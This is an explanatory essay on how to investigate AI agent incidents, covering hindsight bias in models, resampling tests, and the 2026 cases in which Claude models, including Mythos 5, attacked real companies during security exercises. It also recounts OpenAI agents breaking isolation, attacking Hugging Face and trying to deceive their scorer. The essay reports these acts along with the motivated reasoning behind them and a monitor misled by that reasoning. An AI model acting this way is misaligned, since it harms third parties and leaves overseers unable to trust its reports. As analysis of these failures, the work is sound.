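Chalmers favours the thread. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that only the text and the similarity of the program last from one step of a conversation to the next, so the apparent speaker is an illusion. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that a character can be a real pattern even if several running models help produce it.

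Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by describing how the models work. At each step, a model draws on the internal results it computed for all the earlier text. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the 101st step has 64,000 links to those earlier results (8 × 80 × 100). The rabbit example shows that these links can carry a plan that is not yet in the text, though their number alone proves little. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would have to build its own internal states from the words so far, and might end the line with "habit" instead. If the same model moved to another computer, it would rebuild almost exactly the same states. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the instance is a strong candidate, along with two kinds of persona.

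Smolin and Wilder measured how much the choice matters. They had two models reason about a case several times without giving a probability, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. An instance's answer to a question was usually easier to predict from its own answers to other questions than from another instance of the same model's answer to that question, though the other instance's answer also helped somewhat. The rest of the variation arose even when the reasoning was identical, so one answer from a rerun is only a rough measurement, and an investigator should collect many.

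An investigator can choose a unit of analysis without settling the philosophical questions. For a single deletion, the relevant unit is the instance that issued the command, at the moment it did so. If instances all over the company deleted live databases, the investigator needs to examine the model or the instructions they shared. When several instances work together, each needs its own account, just as the captain and first officer of flight 5191 did. An instance planning the clean-up might have read the log but told a second instance only that the server "holds test data", which the second would have had no reason to doubt.

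Summaries create a similar break within a single run. When a context grows too long, many agent systems replace the older part with a summary. Suppose the agent read the log, and the summary included "server checked, contains order data" but omitted that new orders were still arriving. The agent was then like someone taking over a shift with a poor handover note. An investigator reading the full transcript would think the agent ignored the log, when it was no longer in the agent's context. The investigator has to explain the deletion using the context as it stood at that moment, and account separately for the stage before the summary.

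### A thermostat, a chess program and an agent

Suppose somebody puts a lamp next to a thermostat, and the thermostat switches off the boiler in a cold room. Its available information is the temperature at the sensor. The state that drives it may be just a bent strip of metal, and the rationale is that the room is warm enough. Dennett, half in jest, grants a thermostat about six beliefs of this kind. But he points out that the same mechanism, connected to a tank, would regulate the water level, so its state is hardly about rooms or heat. We can reconstruct the thermostat's point of view, but doing so adds nothing, because the lamp warming the sensor already explains why the boiler switched off.

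A chess program is a much better case. The issue of *AI Magazine* that printed Newell's address also carried an expert's notes on a game between a person and the program CHESS 4.9. The program passed up a free pawn, and its opponent made a reply that looked good. The expert, commenting for an audience, reasoned that the program would never have allowed this reply unless it had an answer, so he looked for one and found a bishop move that "wins everything". Assuming that the program had a reason helped him understand the game. He later learned which continuation the program had expected, and that it rated itself only 0.7 of a pawn ahead, while he thought its advantage was much greater. He had therefore credited the program with a stronger reason than its own evaluation supported, and he knew this only because the program had recorded its calculations.

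Later in the game, the program moved a pawn to give its king an escape square, and chose the one square that the enemy bishop could not attack. The expert could see why this was right, but said he was not sure whether the program had done it by accident. A full record of the search could show whether the expert's rationale was also the program's. It was if the program had compared the available pawn moves and rejected the others because of the bishop, but not if it had scored them all equally and taken the first on the list.

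The agent that deleted the database falls between these cases. It is far more versatile than the chess program, so an investigator can predict much more by attributing beliefs to it, but its workings are harder to understand. The investigator has at least three possible explanations and can test them by rerunning the agent from just before the deletion with different edits.

| Edit before the rerun | If it took the server for a copy | If it took the server to be live and went ahead | If it deletes such files out of habit |
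|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the false line | Deletions fall | Little change | Little change |
| Make the incoming orders more prominent | Deletions fall | Little change | Little change |
| Say that it may stop without finishing | Little change | Deletions fall | Little change |

Suppose the agent deletes the database in 45 of 50 reruns with the original instructions, but in only 3 of 50 once the false line is corrected. That would be strong evidence against habit, but weaker evidence against the idea that the agent knew the server was live. "This server is live" also sounds like a request to be careful, and the agent might just be obeying it. Making the orders more prominent avoids this problem because it changes the evidence without adding anything like an instruction.

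The agent may also have accepted the false line because doing so allowed the job to go ahead, a possibility that matters in the dispute over what Claude models believed during the incidents of 2026. It would then have a working belief that the data was a copy, and would pass the first test in the table, but would have formed the belief in a bad way. To check, the investigator could keep the evidence the same and reverse the stakes, so that the agent can finish only if the data is live. If the agent now points to the incoming orders and concludes that the server is live, the task was influencing what it believed.

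The reruns may also show no clear pattern, with the agent calling the data a copy in one answer and protecting it as live in the next. Dennett thinks that when a person's behaviour is this inconsistent, there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. If the agent is this inconsistent, the investigator should report how often it deleted the database under each condition, without saying what it believed.

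## Whether language models can set aside what they know

If the company that lost a day's orders asks the agent why it deleted the database, the agent will already know the outcome from the complaint in its context, just as Ana knew it at her interview. Whether the agent has a hindsight problem like hers depends partly on which model the investigator questions, and when.

### Four ways of asking

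The investigator can question the instance that deleted the database, after it has learned of the loss. The investigator can also have a fresh instance of the same model read the transcript as a document and give its opinion, or question the model mid-run, just before the deletion. A year later, the investigator can ask a newer model, whose training data may include news reports of the incident.

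| Who answers | What it knows | What its answer is |
|---|---|---|
| The same instance, afterwards | Its own transcript, the loss and the complaint | Possibly testimony, but open to hindsight |
| A fresh instance reading the transcript | Whatever is in the file, which need not include the loss | An outsider's reading |
| The same model, questioned mid-run | The context up to the cut, plus the question | The nearest thing to testimony from the time |
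| A later model | The file, plus anything it learned about the incident in training | An outsider's reading, with hindsight that nobody can remove from the file |

Ana's answers are testimony because they draw on her memory of the night. The instance that deleted the database may have something like that memory, since its internal states can carry unwritten plans forward, as in the rabbit rhyme. But it can also work out a plausible reason from its transcript, as any reader could, and its answer alone doesn't show whether it drew on those states or on the transcript.

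The instance has one advantage over Ana. If it wrote "this is only a copy" before the deletion, it can still quote that sentence, unless a summary has replaced that part of its context. Hindsight is more likely to distort what it never wrote down, such as how sure it was or whether it gave the log any weight.

Telling Fischhoff's students to answer as if they did not know the outcome did little to reduce their hindsight bias, so telling an instance to answer as if it had not heard about the loss may also do little.

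### Pretending not to know

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can follow an instruction to set aside what they know. They used 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Varying the person's gender (two values) and race (four) gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a version of each scenario that mentioned neither gender nor race, and gave only that version to a fresh instance of the model. This blinded copy's answer showed what the model would actually decide without the information.

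They measured each answer in logits, as the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". At 0 logits the two answers are equally likely, at 1 the chance of "yes" is about 73%, and at 3 it is about 95%. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table gives the average distance between a model's answer and its blinded copy's answer.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
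|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved both models further from their blinded answers, and asking them to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. For GPT-4.1, the average gap in the odds grew from a factor of about 47 to about 10,000. The effect on decisions was probably smaller than these factors suggest, because a model that goes from 99% to 99.99% sure of "yes" has raised its odds by a factor of about 100 (4.6 logits) without changing its answer.

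The instructions reduced some of the models' preferences between groups. But when asked what they would have decided without the information, the models became much more likely to say "yes", especially in cases where the blinded copy tended to say "no". Their answers were more generous than the decisions they would actually have made. Some of this shift may come from the question's odd wording rather than the information itself. Either way, an investigator who asked an agent "what would you have thought if you hadn't known about the loss?" could get an answer that was wrong in an unpredictable direction.

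The last row of the table bears on whether adding to a context can repair it. In that condition, the conversation included a clean version of the scenario, and the user told the model to consider only that version. The original remained earlier in the context, and the model's answers were still far from the blinded ones.

Giving the models their blinded copy's answer worked much better. Christian and Mazor placed the copy's "yes" or "no" in the conversation, and both models mostly adopted it. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group. When the models had to get the blinded answer themselves, using a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh instance, they often didn't. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool about a quarter of the time, and in a third of those calls it left in a "he" or "she".

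A second experiment tested how the user's own position in a dispute affects a model's judgement. The models read both sides of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over dishes, and chose a side. GPT-4.1 favoured whichever side the user claimed, by 9.34 logits on average. When told not to be biased in the user's favour, it swung 5.94 logits the other way. An agent questioned by an angry customer who says "you destroyed our orders" might similarly accept too much blame, or too little if told to be impartial.

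The two models gave one-word answers about race, gender and users' opinions, not about accidents. Both models are old as of late 2026, and some evidence suggests that newer ones behave differently.

### Tests with outcomes

Earlier models showed hindsight bias in several studies. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in models than in people.

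The most direct test of recent models, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), gives a different result. It used 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one call, the model estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate call, it was told that this outcome had happened and had to estimate the probability from the situation alone, setting that knowledge aside. This is close to Fischhoff's second experiment, except that a model can give both answers without remembering the first.

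GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all rated outcomes as slightly less likely after learning that they had happened. Gemini 3.8 Flash's ratings fell by an average of 3.97 points when it was set to reason at length and 1.94 points when set to reason briefly. Among Fischhoff's students, knowing the outcome had raised ratings by about nine points.

These models may have been overcorrecting, as GPT-4.1 did when told not to side with the user. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.93 points higher when Jhang dropped the instruction to set the outcome aside. When Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned at length, its estimates fell by about four points if it gave a single estimate but rose by half a point if it gave five weighted ones. A bias that changes direction with the answer format is hard to correct for, though at this size it would seldom matter. The situations were harmless and came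 from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, so the results may not carry over to a model explaining its own serious mistake.

Outcome bias has been tested less directly. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, invented 256 routine tasks, each with two tools. In a log of past runs, one tool was clearly more reliable. In a scripted run, an agent sensibly chose the better tool, which then failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh instance then read the lesson and the log and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh instance chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

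Qwen 3.8 Max accounted for much of this, choosing the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Some of the switching may also have been reasonable. When the log did not say that failures were independent, a recent failure could mean the tool had broken, and the effect was about four times as large in those cases. But the lesson added no evidence beyond what was already in the log and the report of the failure.

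The wording of the request for a lesson seems to have contributed. After a failure, the standard instruction told the model to think about why the attempt had failed, which implies that the attempt was flawed. When Nakayashiki tried a neutral instruction that let the model say nothing needed to change, the rate fell to 3.1%. Companies that ask an agent to write its own incident report would do well to avoid asking "What did you do wrong?"

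Since models differ this much, an investigator who has to rely on a model's answer produced with the outcome in the prompt could first test that model. It would be enough to give it invented cases, some with the outcome stated and some without, and compare its estimates.

### A model that has read the reports

Removing the loss from the case file does not help if the model learned about it in training. Forecasting researchers have the same difficulty when they try to test models on past events by telling them to use only what people knew before a certain date.

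Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions. Some of the events were settled before any of the models' training data ended, and the others only afterwards. The models forecast the earlier events much better, presumably because their training data included the answers. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap.

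The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions settled in late 2024, which fell inside DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better than GPT-5.1 on these questions, but no better on events that were new to both.

Two other findings are discouraging for investigators. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and world affairs, perhaps because heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, an AI incident that made headlines would probably be hard to suppress too. The models' written reasoning also didn't show whether they had used later knowledge. Nearly 99% of the reasoning from models trained to reason at length contained no reference to later events, yet their forecasts benefited more from the knowledge they were told to ignore than those of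 other models did.

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, examined what sets off the leak. The test uses 258 monthly snapshots of American economic data from 2005 to mid-2026, each limited to figures published by that month. A model reads a snapshot and proposes eight trading ideas, each with a predicted direction for the market. Each snapshot comes in four versions:

- with the date and other details that identify the period
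- with the date only
- with neither
- with a false date, several years away from the real one

Jia then compared how often a model's answers were pessimistic for 11 crisis months, such as those of late 2008, and for 36 months from three calm years. If adding the date widens the gap between the two rates, the model must be using what it learned about the period in training, because the economic data are the same either way.

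Jia tested 15 models from seven companies. The date widened the difference in all six models from 2026, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it widened the difference by 38 percentage points. Model size did not explain the pattern, and the cause remains unknown. False dates had a similar effect. When Jia labelled calm data with a crisis date, the affected models gave gloomier answers. This suggests they were responding to a general memory of bad times, and not necessarily recalling what the market did next.

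The date was the main trigger for most models, but not for GPT-5.4-mini. The date added 14 points to its difference, and the other identifying details added a further 19. An investigator who removed only the date from a case file would therefore leave more than half of that increase in place. Asking a model whether it recognises the case is not enough either. Qwen3.6-27B could name the right year for only 9% of the undated snapshots, but its difference still grew by 19 points when the date was included.

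The published end date of a model's training data doesn't reliably show whether that data covers an incident. By Jia's measure, some models' usable knowledge stopped as much as eight months before the date their developers gave, and one model's stopped a month after. Questioning the model involved in the incident is safer, because its training ended before the incident happened.

### Restoring an earlier state

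Nobody can recover what Ana had in mind at 02:14, but an investigator can restore the agent to its state just before the deletion, or very close to it, if the company and the developer have kept the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), its exact context at that moment, and its settings. The model can then answer without having to set aside knowledge of the loss, because the loss is in neither its context nor its training data.

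Any of the three can be missing. A developer may have retired the model, or the company may have saved the conversation but not the summary that had replaced part of it. Settings are easy to overlook, but they can change the results. When Jia reran Qwen3.6-27B with its weights stored at a higher numerical precision, the effect of the date fell from 19 points to about 6.

A restored run also provides a strict version of the substitution test, since the replacement is the same model in the same situation. If it deletes the database again in most runs, that shows this model tends to do so, but not that the deletion was reasonable. To judge that, the investigator could give other capable models the same context and see what they do.

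The inserted question may still prompt the agent to give a better answer than the one it was acting on. To check for this, the investigator can let the run continue after the answer. Suppose restored copies delete the database in 90% of runs without the question, but in only 40% with it. The question has then changed what the agent does, so the agent's answer is poor evidence of what it believed before. If the rate stays near 90%, the answer is more credible. The investigator can also vary the question's wording, since no copy remembers earlier interviews.

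Sampling is a further limit. Models normally pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same state can produce different answers. Turning the randomness off may not be enough. Christian and Mazor did so for GPT-4.1 and fixed its random seed, but its probabilities still varied so much between calls that they averaged them over 50 calls. If 30 of 50 reruns from a restored state produce the answer that the server holds only a copy, the true rate of that answer is probably between 46% and 72%. More reruns would narrow that range, but they could not show which answer the original instance would have given.

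## Two accounts of what Claude models believed in the 2026 incidents

Anthropic used mid-run questioning and resampling in 2026, after some of its Claude models broke into real companies' computer systems during security tests. In July it said that the models had acted on a false belief. Six weeks later, in September, it said that it had accepted the models' own statements about this too quickly.

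### The incidents

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine on a made-up network and retrieve hidden data called the flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that had built the exercises. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

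| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public site, then used one firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target, went looking for it, broke into an unrelated company's system and eventually stopped | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised the company |
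| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine after trying to abandon the task and failing | Part of the exercise |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, bringing the total to seven. Each run was the work of a single instance and lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them.

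### The July explanation and its withdrawal

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explained the first three incidents much as a supporter of local rationality would. The prompts had ruled out internet access, so the models took the real systems they came across for part of the exercise, acting under "the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope". Anthropic concluded that this was closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, where alignment means a model's tendency to act as its developer intends.

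This explanation identifies a mistaken belief and its source, as Dennett would require. But the evidence for the belief was mostly what the models wrote while they worked, and some of that did not fit the explanation well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the system clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on.

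On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the explanation. The company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it called biased reasoning.

Anthropic's staff knew that the systems were real when they wrote each account, so hindsight doesn't explain the difference between them. Anthropic was also investigating its own product both times, and the July explanation was more comfortable for the company. Between the two accounts, it tested what the models believed.

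### Testing Mythos 5

Anthropic showed each tool output that Mythos 5 had received, such as a web page or error message, by itself to a separate instance of the model and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the original run, Mythos 5 clearly treated an output as a sign of a real system only three times, or about 1%. It treated 72% of the outputs as part of a simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. Three is 1% of about 300, and the run had 1,881 actions, so these percentages seem to cover only part of the run.

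Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers admitting that they might peaked at about 88% around the 70th action, just after the model had decided to publish the package. It fell to about 15% by the 250th action, and to almost zero after the 870th, when a summary replaced the older part of the context. It was still near zero when the model published the package about 500 actions later, but rose to about 40% after a second summary. The early peak is hard to explain if the model had believed all along that nothing was real.

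The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the people running the exercise would not see. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans, but doesn't consider the effect large. The promise of secrecy may also have led the model to think it had something to confess.

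When the model admitted some chance of harm, often a small one such as 10%, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took the admission back and said that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of them. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% without any new evidence. Deference to the questioner can't explain this, because a model that wanted to agree would have conceded the point. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. This is too strong, since someone without a settled estimate can honestly give two different ones.

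In the resampling experiments, Anthropic edited the evidence at two moments to make the systems look more clearly real or more clearly fake, then let the model continue for five turns. The first moment was the 58th action, when the model was still exploring what it could reach, and the second was the 67th, when it was about to commit to its plan. At the 67th action, signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns whatever the evidence. At the 58th action, the share of reruns in which it acted outside the exercise stayed between about 74% and 89%.

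A blunter edit did change the model's behavior. When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

If Mythos 5 had simply made an honest mistake, clearer signs that the system was real should have changed what it did, as in the test for the database agent, but they did not. However, saying that a target "might be real" is a weak statement that could reflect a rise in the model's estimate from 1% to 10%, so Mythos 5 may still have thought a simulation much more likely. But even a 10% chance of attacking strangers is a good reason to stop and check, and Anthropic found that the model never systematically tested whether its environment was real.

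Anthropic acknowledges other limits to the experiments. The wording of a question changed the answers. Each rerun began partway through a transcript, so the model had to continue from whatever it had already done, and in longer reruns another model made up the tool outputs. Other models also graded most of the results, and staff couldn't check them all. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Oddly, given the July retraction, it still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling, saying that researchers have more experience interpreting them.

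### The other two models

The internal research model took the question of what was real more seriously. After its assigned target shut down, it ran experiments and wrote about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on whether the internet it could reach was real. Some of the evidence was misleading, such as replies that came back implausibly fast for a real connection. The model decided that it was in a replica. It had counted 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while separate instances counted 66%.

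In July, Anthropic noted that this model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic had credited the model for what may have been luck, which is a mild case of outcome bias.

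This model's beliefs did affect its actions. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a made-up one, and it always stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. Its task mattered too. When the instructions allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone.

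Anthropic also told the model that it had been explaining away signs of a real system and asked whether that was biased. The model at least partly agreed every time. Because the question was leading, this agreement is weak evidence on its own. The comparison with Mythos 5 is more informative, because Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked about its own transcript.

Opus 4.7 fits a belief explanation best. When questioned mid-run, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It usually guessed that the organisers had an arrangement with a real company. When Anthropic edited the transcript, further proof that the company was real made little difference, while a sign that access was forbidden made a large one. This is the expected result if Opus 4.7 was acting on the belief that such an arrangement existed.

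| What Anthropic added | Reruns in which the model only read pages or data | Reruns in which it went further, for example by changing data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A message in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

A notice forbidding access is partly an instruction, so the model may have just been obeying it. Even if the belief was sincere, it was careless, and it explains the attack but doesn't make attacking a good decision. In its reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

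### Whether the investigators showed hindsight

Anthropic's September account says Mythos 5 did things it "should have clearly understood" to be outside the exercise, which is the kind of language Dekker warns investigators about. Comparing 79% with 1% also comes close to assuming that if evidence was present, the model could have noticed and understood it.

The separate instances only had to say whether an output looked real or simulated, while the working instance was trying to finish a task and nobody had asked it that question. Similarly, someone asked which runway a sign in a photograph marks will do better than a captain taxiing past the sign in the dark. The internal research model was considering that question, and its gap was much smaller, at 66% against 31%. Anthropic accepts that this accounts for part of the difference between the two models.

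The separate instances also saw each output without the earlier context, including the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement was a good reason to expect a simulation. Anthropic had pointed out in July that exercises often include realistic details, so such details aren't clear evidence that a target is real.

Anthropic's most serious omission is the false-alarm rate, the share of truly simulated outputs that the same instances would call real. Suppose a model trusts its prompt and puts the chance that it is on the real internet at 1%. If its false-alarm rate is 70%, each output judged real multiplies the odds by only about 1.13 (79/70), so reaching even odds would take about 38 of them. If the rate is 10%, each one multiplies the odds by 7.9, and three raise the chance from 1% to 83%. This calculation assumes that the outputs are independent, which they are not,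 because a single good replica of the internet would explain them all. Anthropic could measure the false-alarm rate by showing the instances outputs from an exercise that stayed sealed off.

The result of editing the evidence is harder to attribute to hindsight. The comparison is between Mythos 5 and itself, on the same task with the same prompt, and nobody has to decide what the model ought to have noticed. The model's statements showed that it had taken in the new evidence, but its actions hardly changed. An investigator's knowledge that the systems were real could not produce that pattern. Hindsight could still have affected which moments Anthropic chose to replay and which clues it thought would be convincing.

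Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of accepting the model's own explanation. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a model that checks transcripts for misconduct, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The July account had relied on the same reasoning.

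### The British incident

A separate incident provides a check on some of these findings. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was running its own capture-the-flag exercises. UK AISI reported in August that models had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody suffered real-world harm.

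In August, the institute was more careful about saying what a model believed than Anthropic had been in July. Its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, called it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. It notes that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. A misconfiguration therefore can't explain why Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was simulated.

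The institute published its own study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on the same day. The researchers began with the summary that Mythos 5 would have worked from just before it submitted the malicious code. In that summary, the model had misleadingly called the people involved "personas", which may have caused its false belief. They replaced such words with neutral ones and added as many as 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

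After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when left to continue, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This looks worse than Anthropic's result, in which one plain statement stopped the original plan, but differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to the plan. The British researchers put their clarifications in a summary that still listed the attack among the next steps, after the model had already acted against the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that a prohibition on the attack would normally appear in the prompt instead. Someone who takes over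 a shift with a contradictory handover note may also follow the wrong half of it, but anyone who reads "do not attack" in such a note should stop and ask.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that a real person would be harmed. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

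The study also partly addresses the worry about hindsight. As Mythos 5 continued its attack, it said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, just as its admissions of harm had become rarer in Anthropic's transcript. To test whether new evidence justified the change, the researchers showed Opus 5 the tool outputs from 25 runs, without Mythos 5's reasoning or any indication of whether the maintainer was real. In 18 runs, Opus 5 judged that the evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the evidence supported a link in one run and counted neither way in six. This is close to the blinded review that Anthropic's comparison lacked, although the tool outputs came from a simulator.

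### False belief, fixation, rationalisation or indifference

One of several possible explanations for the evidence on Mythos 5 is that it sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Its prompt gave it a reason to believe this, and its training may have too, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations. Anthropic ran 150 simulated versions of the exercise, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of them. Its reasoning never described both the systems and the people as real in those runs. But sincere belief alone does not explain why its actions stayed the same when Anthropic's edits led it to say that the target might be real, or why it attacked the maintainer in the British experiment.

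The model's fixation on its first assessment explains more. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model worked between the reminder and the next action.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the context after three turns, but the model's own activity had weakened its effect. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The term describes what happened but doesn't explain it, which is often also true of "fixation" when applied to people.

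Rationalisation would mean that the conclusion the model needed shaped its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues favour this explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Another, which was circular, was that an exercise must have a solution, so the person the model had decided to attack must be part of it.

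All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of rationalisation than it seems, because the researchers knew the maintainer was real, and people spot a bad argument more quickly when they know its conclusion is false. A model that often gives the wrong answer will also use more arguments from a list of bad reasons for that answer. The model backed down when Anthropic challenged it, which is better evidence of rationalisation.

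Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. Of 234 places where the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, the translation described it as real in 44. The translations are sometimes made up, so Anthropic regards this as only weak evidence that the model doubted what it wrote. A better test would reverse the stakes, so that the model could finish only if the systems were real, but the September account doesn't include one.

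The remaining possibility is that the model did not much care whether its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. When it did not, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. Anthropic also found five places where Mythos 5 remarked that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real, though it was not considering a harmful action in any of them. Complete indifference is unlikely, however, because a model that did not care would have ignored Anthropic's plain statement that the system was live.

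Mythos 5 probably did have something like a belief that it was in a simulation, but held it in a way that let it continue the task. Ordinary evidence could change what it said about the belief without changing what it did, and only a flat contradiction at the right moment reliably stopped the original plan. This combines fixation with some rationalisation, and the tests don't show how much of each. The July explanation was therefore incomplete rather than simply false, because it identified the belief but didn't explain why the model kept it or why so much doubt had so little effect on its actions.

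A decision Anthropic made during training may be part of the answer. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. Staff found the version without this training much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving the training out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. The choice looks worse now than it could have then, and the people who made it deserve the same allowance for hindsight as an operator.

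### OpenAI's agents and the check that did not exist

In another incident that July, investigators could establish a false belief much more firmly. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of security tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate the Claude incidents as well.

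The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags for their tasks, so they didn't need to attack Hugging Face to get correct answers. But they had read the paper describing the tests, and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check, and the agents could simply have submitted the flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

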